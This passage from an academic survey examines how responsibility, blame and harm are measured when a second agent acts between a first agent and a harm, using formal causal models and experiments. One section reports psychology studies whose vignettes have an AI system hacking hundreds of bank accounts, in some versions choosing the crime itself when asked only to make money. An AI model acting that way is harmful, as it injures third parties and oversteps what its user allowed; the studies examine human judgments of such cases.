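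This hypothesis makes different predictions from one about freedom. A relay that works only now and then should reduce the earlier agent's share as much as an impulsive person does. A dependable arsonist should hardly reduce the hirer's share, however freely he acts. Carro and Lagnado report that Engelmann and Waldmann (2022) found something similar for distance. People generally judge an agent more leniently the further the agent is from a harm, because they infer that the harm was less likely, but this effect tends to disappear when they think each link in the chain is strong.

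The finding about sufficiency also fits the robustness explanation, since an act that reliably leads to an outcome is nearly sufficient for it. But sufficiency explained only part of the preference for voluntary causes, and changes in probability mostly did not predict that preference in the earlier experiments. Robustness probably explains some of the effect of free choice, but these studies give no reason to think it explains all of it.

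### Chains of a human and an AI system

If the second agent is an AI system, researchers can change how free it seems without changing what it does. In Carro and Lagnado's Study 2, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user. In one version, the user tells it to make money by infiltrating the bank. In another, he asks it only to make money, and the AI decides to hack the bank. In Study 3, the AI gives the instruction and a human does the hacking. People rated how much each agent caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

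| Who gives the instruction | Who hacks the bank | Who chooses hacking as the means | Rating of the instructor | Rating of the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | AI | human | 82 | 62 |
| human | AI | AI | 51 | 80 |
| AI | human | AI | 56 | 84 |
| AI | human | human | 27 | 93 |

Carro and Lagnado attribute the difference between the top two rows largely to autonomy, arguing that people see the AI as more of a cause when it chooses the means itself. However, the user's request also changes from a crime to something innocent, so the normality account predicts that the user's rating will fall. If causes compete, it can also explain why the AI's rating rises, even though the hacking is just as wrong in both versions. Another version supports the normality account. In it, the user only tells the AI about his political ambitions, and the AI chooses both the goal and the means. The AI is considerably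 more autonomous in this version, but the ratings were 78 for the AI and 48 for the user, almost the same as when the AI chose only the means.

The better evidence for freedom comes from comparing the first and third rows. In both, one agent orders the hacking and the other carries it out. The hacker's rating is 84 for a human and 62 for an AI, and the instructor's is 82 for a human and 56 for an AI. A model based only on the order of events and the rules they break would treat the two chains alike. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse the instruction and an AI as acting under the user's control.

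People might instead regard humans as more important causes than AI systems, whatever their role. To rule this out, we need a chain in which both agents are human. Carro and Lagnado report that Cheung and colleagues (2024) studied such chains and found that people generally named the person who carried out the act, not the one who instigated it. So people tend to name a human who follows an instruction as the cause instead of the human who gave it, but they don't do this when an AI follows the instruction, as we would expect if freedom matters. However, people gave the human hacker 87 for blame and the AI hacker only 47, so they may have thought that the same hacking was a worse violation when a human did it, which remains a problem for this interpretation.

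The AI instructor's average causal rating stayed above zero even when the human was free to refuse. It was 56 when the AI ordered the hacking, and 27 when the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack. Answers varied widely, with standard deviations above 30, so some participants may not have seen the AI as a cause at all. But the human's freedom seems mostly to have reduced the earlier agent's causal share.

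Study 4 adds the AI's developer, which makes the case fairly similar to that of Anne and malicious Bob. In the version where the user orders the hacking, the developer had learned from security tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. The user then deliberately exploits the system, which under Hart and Honoré's rule should break the causal chain from the developer to the losses. Yet people rated the developer 78 as a cause and the user 86, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is the strongest evidence here that ordinary judgment does not follow the rule, at least when the earlier agent was at fault, unlike a shop that sells petrol lawfully.

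Adding the developer reduced the user's rating only when the AI had chosen to hack the bank. In that version, it fell from 51 to 38, even though the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. When the user had ordered the hacking himself, his rating did not change significantly (82 to 86). The AI's ratings did not change significantly in either version. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to the chain affects only how people judge the other humans.

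Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each agent. The average estimate for the user who ordered the hacking was 24 out of 100 in Study 2 but 59 in Study 4, which includes the developer. His causal rating was above 80 in both studies. People can evidently regard someone as a major cause of a harm while thinking it would probably have happened anyway, so their ratings do not simply follow the but-for test.

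### What a normality ranking leaves out

A ranking based on how common acts are and which rules they break explains the pen and wire cases and Zoe's rating when she logs in first. It also matches people's judgment of the developer better than the legal rule does. In the Anne and Bob model, Anne remains a cause however malicious Bob is, and people likewise still treat a negligent developer as a cause after a malicious user has acted.

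But such a ranking does not explain why people more often judge a later act to be a cause than an equally permissible earlier one, or why they are less willing to name any cause when the outcome is bad. It also has trouble explaining the difference between human and AI hackers. Halpern and Hitchcock leave it to psychologists and philosophers to decide which factors belong in the ranking, so a modeller could add freedom and treat a freely chosen wrong as less normal than the same wrong done under orders. That might fit the ratings, but the model would then be using freedom as an input, not replacing it with abnormality.

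Even if a model fit people's judgments better, we would still not know how to measure harm. Carro and Lagnado present their work as descriptive, and some of the influences on these judgments look like poor guides to how much harm someone caused. Most people judged Zoe to be the cause because she broke the company's rule about logging in, although the rule existed so that someone could answer the phone and had nothing to do with the email. In Study 5, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. When the AI had chosen to hack the bank, this description reduced the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although he had made the same request. A measure of how much harm he caused should not halve because someone describes the software in more detail.

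Moral disagreement is another difficulty for a measure of harm based on people's causal judgments. Hitchcock and Knobe report an experiment in which supporters and opponents of abortion rights made different causal judgments about acts intended to end a pregnancy. With such a measure, people who agreed on every effect of an act could get different results because they disagreed about whether it was wrong.

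Courts have more reason to follow ordinary usage, since they often appeal to common sense about causes and must explain their decisions to the public. But they usually consider fault separately. If a judgment of wrongness has already affected the causal finding, as Knobe and Shapiro propose, a court that adds a penalty for fault may count the same wrong twice. Surveys of how people use the word "cause" also cannot establish or refute Simester's fairness argument for stopping at the arsonist in a criminal trial.

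## Degrees of responsibility and blame when another agent acts in between

We can also use the equations to measure a person's share in a harm, without asking how people use the word "cause". In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern start with the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single supporter could have, and each seems less responsible.

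An act that is not a cause of an outcome under Halpern and Pearl's definition has a *degree of responsibility* of 0 for it. If the act is a cause, its degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on the act. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each vote for the winner has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other votes must change first, so each vote has degree 1/6.

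In the seller case, the fire already depends on the sale, so k is 0 and the shop scores 1. The buyer, the hirer, the hired arsonist, and Anne also score 1, as does Bob, whether he is careless or malicious. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the buyer's full responsibility doesn't reduce the shop's.

An agent's degree of responsibility falls when there are other sufficient causes. If ten arsonists independently light fires, any one of which would destroy the building, each scores 1/10. If one hirer pays all ten, and none would act without the money, each arsonist scores 1/2, because changing only the payment removes the other nine fires. The hirer scores 1 however many people he pays.

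The shop that sold the petrol is harder to score when a willing competitor is next door, because its degree of responsibility depends on which worlds the modeller allows. The definitions of actual cause let us hold fixed that the buyer did not go next door. No other variable then has to change, and the shop scores 1. But a modeller may rule out a world in which a determined arsonist walks past an open petrol shop. We then have to close the competitor's shop, which is one change, and the score drops to 1/2.

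Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests alternatives, such as 1/2ᵏ, or weights that make some variables count for more than others. Giving free decisions more weight cannot lower the shop's degree of responsibility in the simple seller case, because no variable has to change there, so there is nothing to weight.

### Blame before the event

We calculate the degree of responsibility as if we knew all the facts. A shopkeeper does not know what a customer will do, so Chockler and Halpern define a second measure, the *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility the agent should expect to bear. To calculate it, we multiply the probability of each situation the agent considers possible before acting by the degree of responsibility the act would have in that situation, then add up the results.

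"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it, and all ten shoot. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the customer will burn a building with the petrol, and that the customer can't get petrol elsewhere. The shopkeeper's responsibility is 1 if the customer burns the building and 0 if he doesn't, so the shopkeeper's degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.3 if someone leaves a drum of petrol beside the building when there is a 0.3 chance that lightning will strike it. Another person's decision, like the weather, reduces the earlier agent's blame only because it is uncertain.

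The measure therefore resembles the foreseeability tests of tort law more than Hart and Honoré's rule. In Simester's example, an attacker leaves his victim where a rival gang might find him, and his degree of blame is roughly the probability he assigned to the gang killing the victim. A hirer who is 90% sure that the arsonist will set the fire has a degree of blame of 0.9, as does a shop that is 90% sure that its customer will cause harm.

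Anne's blame for the fire is the same whether Bob lights the petrol carelessly or on purpose. Suppose that when she spills it, there is a 0.20 chance that someone will light it carelessly and a 0.01 chance that someone will light it on purpose. Her blame is 0.21 in both cases. It falls to 0.01 only if we describe the outcome more narrowly, as a fire that someone started deliberately. That figure is low because arsonists are rare, and it would be higher if they were more common.

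### Comparing the act with an alternative

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and the agent's other options out of their definitions of responsibility and blame. In their example, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to decide whether he acted wrongly, we would also have to consider what else he could have done.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both. They first compare the act a with an alternative a′. Let δ be the probability of the outcome φ if the agent does a, minus its probability if the agent does a′, or 0 if that difference is negative. Let c(a) and c(a′) be the expected costs of the two acts. The *degree of blameworthiness* of a for φ, relative to a′, is

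δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The overall degree is the highest value that any alternative gives.

The fraction reduces blame when the better act has a higher cost than the act the agent chose. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for Tom's death. The modeller chooses N, and a larger N makes cost matter less.

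Let N be 10, and suppose that refusing a customer costs the shop 2 units more than serving him. A hirer who does not pay saves money, so the fraction for the hirer is 1. With the rates of arson used earlier, the results are:

| First agent | Chance of fire with the act | Chance without it | δ | Cost fraction | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shop, ordinary customer | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
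| shop, customer it knows to be an arsonist | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| hirer | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |

The first and third rows differ widely, mostly because the hirer can rely on the man he hires. Once the shop knows its customer, it differs from the hirer only in the cost of losing a sale. With a very large N, both scores are about 0.89.

### What the first agent was trying to do

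Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention does separate them. Roughly, an agent who does *a* intends to affect a variable if, with that variable fixed at the value *a* would give it, some alternative would be at least as good for the agent as *a*. The agent would then have no reason to prefer *a* to that alternative. Because an agent may have several aims, the definition looks for a minimal set of variables with this property. It also assumes that agents maximize expected utility.

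Suppose the hirer values the fire at 20 and pays 5 for it. Paying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13. If the building would burn with probability 0.9 even without the payment, keeping the money would have an expected utility of 18, so the hirer would not pay. He therefore intends to affect whether the building burns, and since he prefers a fire to no fire, he intends the fire.

The shopkeeper who knows his customer is an arsonist earns 2 from the sale and values a fire at −1. He thinks a fire is 90% likely if he sells, so selling is worth 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 to him. If we fix the fire at whatever the sale would produce, refusing is worth −0.9 and he would still sell, so he does not intend the fire even though he expects it. If we fix his earnings instead, refusing is worth almost 2 and he would refuse, so he does intend to make money.

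If the seller has a grudge against the building's owner that makes the fire worth 5 to him, selling is worth 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. If we hold either the takings or the fire fixed, selling is still the better choice, but if we hold both fixed, he gains nothing by selling. He therefore intends both, although the sale, the customer and his blameworthiness are unchanged.

This matches the common view that the hirer is worse than the shop, but it is based on the first agent's aims, while Hart and Honoré's rule is based on the second agent's. We could use the same method to find out whether Bob intended the fire, but the answer would not affect Anne's score.

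The same is true of coercion. If someone will kill Bob unless he throws the cigarette, the cost of refusing is almost N, and his blameworthiness falls close to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that if we think he had no real choice, we can model him as having only one possible act, in which case he did not intend to do it. Bob's lack of freedom clears him without changing Anne's score, whereas the law can clear Anne because Bob acted freely.

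A more serious difficulty arises when the harm would have happened anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a story by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith while Black waits to make Jones shoot Smith if Jones does not poison him. If Jones is certain that Black would succeed, δ is 0 and Jones is not blameworthy for the death, although he caused and intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this because nobody is certain of such things, and any doubt makes the score positive. But a hirer who is 99% sure that a rival has also paid for the fire would get a score of about 0.01, which is very low for someone who paid to have a building burned down.

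### Sharing blame among a group

The same difficulty affects groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so each does too, and the fish die out. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0 because he was nearly certain the fish would die out whatever he did, even though together the fishermen wiped them out.

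Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group, asking how much its members could have lowered the probability of the harm by coordinating, and at what cost. The formula for the group's blameworthiness has the same form as the one above, with coordinated alternatives in place of individual acts. The fishermen, as a group, are hardly to blame if they have no common language, because the cost of coordinating is then very high, but they are greatly to blame if they could easily have agreed on fines.

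Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the total using the *Shapley value*, a standard tool from cooperative game theory. If the members join the group one at a time, each adds something to what the group could have prevented. A member's share is the average of that addition over every possible order of joining. They want the shares to add up to the group's total and not to depend on the members' names. They also want a member's share not to fall when that member's contributions to every subgroup rise. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions.

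In one example, five of a committee's seven members vote against a bill that needs four votes to pass. One of the five believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting for it, that members could raise these chances by putting pressure on one another, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000 units. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.39 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500 units, the group's blameworthiness would be the same, but hers would rise to 0.120.

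Friedenberg and Halpern do not discuss the hirer, but their method can be applied to him. Suppose the arsonist is sure to act if the hirer pays him, and neither would lose much by holding back. Either could have prevented the fire alone, and together they could have done no more to prevent it. Whoever joins the group first adds 1 to its blame and the other adds 0, so each one's average over the two orders is 1/2. Unlike the degree of responsibility, this measure splits the blame between them.

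If the hirer installs a timer instead of paying an arsonist, he is the only agent and his share is 1. If the hirer threatens to kill the arsonist, the arsonist could refuse only by risking death, so the arsonist adds almost nothing in either order and the hirer's share is again nearly 1. The second agent's freedom therefore reduces the first agent's blame, as Hart and Honoré would expect, but only by half. The reduction doesn't depend on malice. Careless Bob could have kept his cigarette as easily as malicious Bob, so Anne gets 1/2 in both cases. A third person who could easily have stopped the fire would reduce everyone's share to 1/3.

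Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also use the Shapley value, but they measure what agents are able to do and ignore how much they would lose by doing it. Two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. If both had braked, they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which leaves 0.88 of the responsibility to divide between them. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had the better chance of stopping. By this measure, an arsonist who could not have stopped himself passes his share to the hirer, but one who gave in to a threat keeps his share, since he could still have refused.

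### Beckers's two conditions

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, tries to account for harms that would have happened anyway without appealing to group responsibility. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent's act caused it and the agent believed that some other act would have avoided responsibility. Beckers also requires that the agent controlled the act, but assumes this condition is met. For example, an AI system counts as having control whenever its program runs correctly.

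Beckers uses the counterfactual NESS definition for the causal condition. The act must belong to a set of actual events that was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without the act, or it must lead to the outcome through a chain of such links. There must also be an alternative act that would not have led to the outcome along the same path or any part of it. A but-for cause always passes this test, so the sale passes it whatever the buyer's state of mind.

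The test also covers the henchman who shoots when his leader does, whom Halpern's 2015 definition leaves out. It excludes an earlier agent whose intermediary backs out. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C, who fires only if B does not, shoots the prisoner. Halpern's 2015 definition makes A's loading part of a cause of the death. Beckers rejects this, even if A loaded the gun firmly believing that B would use it.

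The agent meets the epistemic condition if, by the agent's own beliefs, another act would have made the outcome less likely. The agent also meets it if another act would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

In one of Beckers's examples, an assassin can turn on a switch that guarantees an explosion. If he leaves it off, the bomb explodes only if a second assassin turns on another switch, and the first assassin thinks the probability of that is 0.6. Because of the wiring, turning his own switch on lowers the chance that he will be a cause of the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4. An earlier theory by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, which told agents only to avoid being causes, would therefore excuse him for making the explosion certain.

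Under the second alternative, a seller can be responsible even if the customer would otherwise buy elsewhere. Suppose the shopkeeper knows that a customer he turns away will buy next door, and thinks the chance of arson is 0.3 either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula assigns him zero blame. Beckers holds him responsible, because he could have refused and someone else would then have caused any fire.

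Beckers's degree of responsibility is the rise in the probability of the outcome plus a weight α times the rise in the probability of causing it. The replaceable seller scores 0 + 0.3α, and a seller with no competitor scores 0.3 + 0.3α. This ordering seems sensible, but the replaceable seller's score depends entirely on α, and Beckers does not say how large α should be.

### Could the first agent have guaranteed it?

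Another group of definitions requires more than a change in probability. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider agents who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what earlier agents did. They hold an agent responsible for a bad outcome only if the agent could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the later agents did.

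They illustrate this with a road accident. A car driver brakes at a yellow light, and a heavy lorry behind him cannot stop in time. The car driver is responsible because he would have avoided the collision by driving on, whatever the lorry driver did. The lorry driver is not responsible because he could do nothing to prevent the collision once the car had braked.

Anne is responsible by this definition because, if she had been careful, there would have been no petrol to light, whatever Bob chose to do. A shop that is the only source of petrol is responsible for the same reason. Bob is responsible too, malicious or not, because he could have kept his cigarette. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) has a similar result for a decision to launch nuclear missiles that passes through three people, starting with the President. Each of them could have stopped the launch, so all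 three are responsible if the missiles fly, and the later decisions do not clear the President.

The replaceable seller is not responsible, because the second shop may sell the petrol if he refuses, so he has no action that guarantees the building's safety. This holds even if the second shopkeeper had privately resolved never to serve this customer. The first sale was then a but-for cause of the fire, but the first shopkeeper still could not have guaranteed that there would be no fire, because the second was free to sell. He would be responsible if the second shop had been empty and boarded up. The freedom of his rival, who sold nothing, therefore relieves the first shopkeeper of responsibility, while the arsonist's freedom makes no difference.

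This can leave nobody responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call a *responsibility gap*. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board supports it and the governor then grants it. Suppose the board refuses and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent. The board could not have ensured that he lived, because the governor might have refused too, and the governor could do nothing once the board had refused, so neither counts as responsible.

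The ordinary arson case has no such gap, because the buyer acts last and can always decide not to start the fire. But suppose the customer is a small child who will certainly start a fire with any petrol he gets, and so does not count as an agent. If the first shop sells to him, nobody is responsible, because the first shop could not have stopped the second from selling and the second could not undo the first sale.

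In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) address this responsibility gap by asking who could have prevented it. If the first shop had refused, the second would have known that it alone decided whether the child got petrol, and would have been responsible for any fire. The first shop is therefore *second-order responsible*, meaning it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the fire. They prove that when n agents each act once, somebody is always responsible at the nth order or below.

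Responsibility under this definition also depends on ownership. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) shows that combining several parties into one can often close a responsibility gap, since the combined party may be able to guarantee what none of them could alone. A company that owned both petrol shops could keep the child from getting petrol, so it would be responsible for the fire. Splitting it into two companies would remove that responsibility, even if the staff behaved as before. That is a good reason not to use this definition alone to decide who pays for the damage.

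### The shopkeeper who does not ask

All the measures that use an agent's beliefs seem to assign less blame to an agent who stays ignorant. Suppose a customer behaves oddly and would admit, if asked, that he is planning a fire. If the shopkeeper sells him petrol without asking, and still believes that the chance of arson is 0.05, the shopkeeper's degree of blame is 0.05. It might be 0.9 if he had asked, got an honest answer and sold the petrol anyway.

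Chockler and Halpern reply that the formula does not have to use the agent's actual beliefs. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know about this side effect, so the degree of blame is 0 if it is calculated from the doctor's own beliefs. But the medical literature described the danger, and a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs the doctor would have had after doing so. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply the same reasoning to a drunk driver who felt perfectly safe.

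We could also measure blame by what the agent believes after the event. Once the shopkeeper learns that the customer burned the building with petrol from the shop and had no other source, the shopkeeper's blame is 1 under his new beliefs. According to Chockler and Halpern, Hart and Honoré record that different legal theories have judged agents by what they believed, what they should have believed, or what they believed after the event.

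The reply works, but the formula cannot determine how much a shopkeeper ought to find out about his customers. That standard has to come from law or morality, and the choice of standard can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Here it changes the result from 0.05 to 0.9.

The corrected figure is also the same for a shopkeeper who deliberately avoided finding out and one who was merely too tired to ask. We could distinguish them using Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention if we treat keeping quiet as a separate act. Suppose asking takes the first man no effort, but he would feel obliged to refuse the sale if he learned the truth. If he would stay ignorant even after asking, he would have no reason to keep quiet, so by this definition he intended to stay ignorant. The tired man would still rather not ask, because asking takes effort whatever he learns,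 so he did not intend to stay ignorant.

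## Harm measured against a default, and who it blames for a second agent's act

Measures of blame start from what the first agent knew and could have done, while definitions of harm start from how well off the victim, here the owner of the building, ends up.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the *counterfactual comparative account* as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an act harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off on balance had the agent not done it. The owner would have been better off if the shop had not sold the petrol, so the shop harmed the owner. The buyer also harmed the owner, as did both the hirer and the hired arsonist in the other case. The account applies the but-for test to well-being, and, as before, a second agent's decision does not stop the first agent's act from meeting the test.

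The comparative account has trouble with preemption, where something else would have done the same damage. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) imagine a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have attacked it and killed everyone there. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing, so on this account it did not harm them.

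The account also has trouble distinguishing harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, repeats Ben Bradley's case in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which Bradley finds implausible. By the same test, the Joker also harmed Robin, although Batman made the decision. Bradley concludes that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

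Others have tried to repair the account. Justin Klocksiem distinguishes between harm occurring and an agent doing harm, a proposal that Carlson, Johansson and Risberg reject in *Doing Harm*. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that the account goes wrong by judging every act by the same criterion, when only some alternatives are relevant. The two definitions that use causal models each add a default, one for the victim's outcome and the other for the agent's act. This difference determines what each definition implies about the shop example.

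### A default for the outcome

Beckers and colleagues add three things to a causal model: a variable O for the outcome, a function u that gives the victim's utility (well-being) for each outcome, and a default utility d. Suppose that X = x and O = o in fact. Then X = x harms the victim if there is an alternative act x′ such that:

- **H1.** u(o) < d.
- **H2.** For some outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o), X = x *rather than* X = x′ causes O = o *rather than* O = o′.

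The causal part of H2 is Halpern's 2015 definition with the alternatives named, so we may hold other variables at their actual values. *Strict harm* adds a third clause:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome if X had been x′ and nothing else were held fixed.

H3 excludes cases in which the alternative would really have led to something worse.

This solves both problems. In the drone case, we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill the refugees. The refugees would then have survived without the bombing, so the bombing harmed them if the default is being alive. In the golf clubs case, the default is that Robin has no clubs, so H1 fails. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, Beckers and colleagues would find a higher default plausible, and under that default Batman would have harmed him.

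To say how much harm an act did, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a paper they expanded in 2026, use the quantity

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and take its largest value over all the alternatives x′ and outcomes o′ for which the act is a cause. If it is a cause for none of them, the harm is 0. They illustrate the formula with a restaurant bill of $100, where the customary tip is $20 and each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, so that d is 0.2. Alice has only $5 with her and leaves $1. The harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because $5 was the most she could have given. If she had been carrying $30, it would have been 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

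Neither side discusses the petrol cases, but both definitions apply to them. Let the owner's utility be 1 if the building stands and 0 if it burns, and let the default d be 1. Selling the petrol rather than refusing caused a fire rather than no fire, so the shop's harm is min(1, 1) − 0 = 1. The buyer, the hirer and the hired arsonist also score 1. All four scores fall to 0.4 at d = 0.4. At d = 0, nobody, including the man who lit the fire, counts as having harmed the owner.

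For anyone whose act was a cause of the loss, the harm is min(d, b) − u(o), or 0 if that is negative, where b is the utility of the best outcome that a different act by that person could have produced. The default d and the actual utility u(o) are the victim's, so they are the same for every agent and only b can differ. It might differ if the buyer, without the shop's petrol, would have used a weaker fuel that destroyed half the building. With d = 1, the shop would then score 0.5 and the buyer 1. To bring the shop's score down to 0 by changing the default, a modeller has to set d no higher than u(o), and then H1 fails for everyone.

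Beckers and colleagues allow the default to depend on the context. A modeller could therefore use a low default when a shop sells petrol and a high one when someone hires an arsonist. The hirer would then count as causing harm and the shop would not. But the shop's customer acts in the same context as the shop, so he would not count as causing harm either when he burns the building down.

Different victims can have different defaults, and Beckers and colleagues use this to explain why a hospital should not kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, to save five patients who need organs. They set everyone's default at their current state of health, and conclude that taking Billy's organs harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody. This conclusion requires the patients' default to be so low that dying does not put them below it. But if a poisoner had destroyed the five patients' organs, their default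 would have to be higher than death for the poisoner to have harmed them, and the hospital would then harm them too by sparing Billy. The default does not distinguish the poisoner from the hospital because it describes the patients, not the agents.

### A default for the act

Richens and colleagues compare what the agent did with a *default action*, written ā. Let a be the actual act, x the circumstances that the act does not affect, and y the outcome. The harm is

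h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y would have been y\* under ā | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum is over every possible outcome y\* (an integral if outcomes are continuous). We use what happened to work out which outside factors were probably at work, replace the agent's act with the default, and see what would have followed. Only outcomes better than the actual one count towards harm. Outcomes that are worse count towards *benefit*, which has the same formula with the two utilities exchanged.

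Before the event, we calculate expected harm by averaging over the outcomes that the act might have. Of the earlier 1,000 customers, 290 would burn a building only if they got the shop's petrol, and 10 would do so anyway. The expected harm of selling is 0.29 if the default is to refuse, but 0 if the default is to sell, because the act is then the same as the default. For the hirer, the rates used earlier give an expected harm of 0.89 if the default is not to pay, assuming that payment never puts the arsonist off.

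Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default. The same difference is therefore compatible with different amounts of harm. Suppose the 10 customers who start fires after a refusal do it out of spite, and would have done nothing with a full can. Then 300 others must start fires only if they get the petrol. Selling now has an expected harm of 0.30 and an expected benefit of 0.01, and the difference is still 0.29.

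Those spiteful customers matter if the town is considering a ban. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) describes a common medical version of the definition, in which a treatment is harmful if anyone might do worse with it than under the existing standard of care. If selling is the standard, the ban is harmful by this test, even though it cuts fires from 300 to 10. A rival definition, "interventionist harm", is based on utility across the whole population, and by that definition the ban would not be harmful.

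The table shows the harm each agent did to the owner after a fire, assuming nobody else would have supplied the petrol or started the fire.

| Agent | Harm if default utility is 1 | Harm if default utility is 0 | Default action | Harm against default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shop that sells lawfully | 1 | 0 | sell | 0 |
| shop that sells unlawfully | 1 | 0 | refuse | 1 |
| hirer | 1 | 0 | do not pay | 1 |
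| buyer or hired arsonist | 1 | 0 | do not start a fire | 1 |
| Anne | 1 | 0 | take care | 1 |

Measuring harm against a default action gives the verdicts most people want: the lawful shop did no harm, and the hirer and both arsonists did. This works because each agent has a separate default. But we get those defaults, that a shop sells and a hirer does not pay, from our view of how shops and hirers ought to behave, not from the equations. We relied on the same kind of view when ranking worlds by normality.

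The second agent's freedom makes no difference under either definition, just as it makes none in the normality ranking. Measured against a default of taking care, Anne scores 1 whether Bob was careless or malicious.

Richens and colleagues also allow the default to be a policy. For example, the shop's default might be to sell unless it knows that the customer is an arsonist. Measured against that policy, the expected harm is 0 for selling to an ordinary customer and, with the earlier rates, 0.89 for selling to a known arsonist. This is close to how negligence law works. The policy takes the place of the reasonable shopkeeper, and the modeller has to decide what a reasonable shopkeeper does.

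The two definitions also give different results for a shop whose customer would otherwise have bought next door. Under the first, the sale is still an actual cause of the fire, so the harm is 1. Under the second, unless we count only some of the causal routes, the harm is 0 even with refusal as the default, because the building would have burned anyway.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) mixes the two approaches. It takes Beckers, Chockler and Halpern as its example of a causal account of harm, but its formal version has a baseline decision and no default utility. That version uses the probability that the other decision would have turned out badly, given that the baseline turned out well. For the shop, with refusal as the baseline, this is the probability of sufficiency, which was about 0.29 for the original 1,000 customers.

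### Alice's golf club and Eve's robbery

Richens and colleagues offer several counterexamples to measuring harm against a default utility, and in the most important one a second agent does the damage. Alice can give Bob her golf clubs but has no obligation to. Unknown to Alice, Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare to if he were holding a club. Alice keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Bob.

Let Bob's utility be 0 if Eve robs him, 0.8 if she does not and he has no clubs, and 1 if she does not and he has them. The natural default utility is 0.8. Eve's harm is then 0.8, and Alice's is min(0.8, 1) − 0, which is also 0.8. Alice's harm is 0 only if we lower the default utility to 0, but then Eve's harm is 0 too. Richens and colleagues think that Alice merely failed to benefit Bob, and they get that result by treating keeping the clubs as her default action.

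The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* does not answer this example or the other counterexamples in which a second agent acts. It refers readers to the earlier work for objections to the yes-or-no definition, and the reply is in the 2024 journal article. Beckers and colleagues accept that Alice harmed Bob. They say that causing someone to be without golf clubs is very different from causing him to be robbed, and that a default utility captures this difference. They add that harm is morally neutral. A forest fire can harm people without doing anything wrong, so saying that Alice harmed Bob does not mean blaming her.

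They also reverse the example. Alice has the same obligations whether or not Eve is waiting outside, so if those obligations determine the default action, her choice must be harmless in both cases, whatever happens to Bob.

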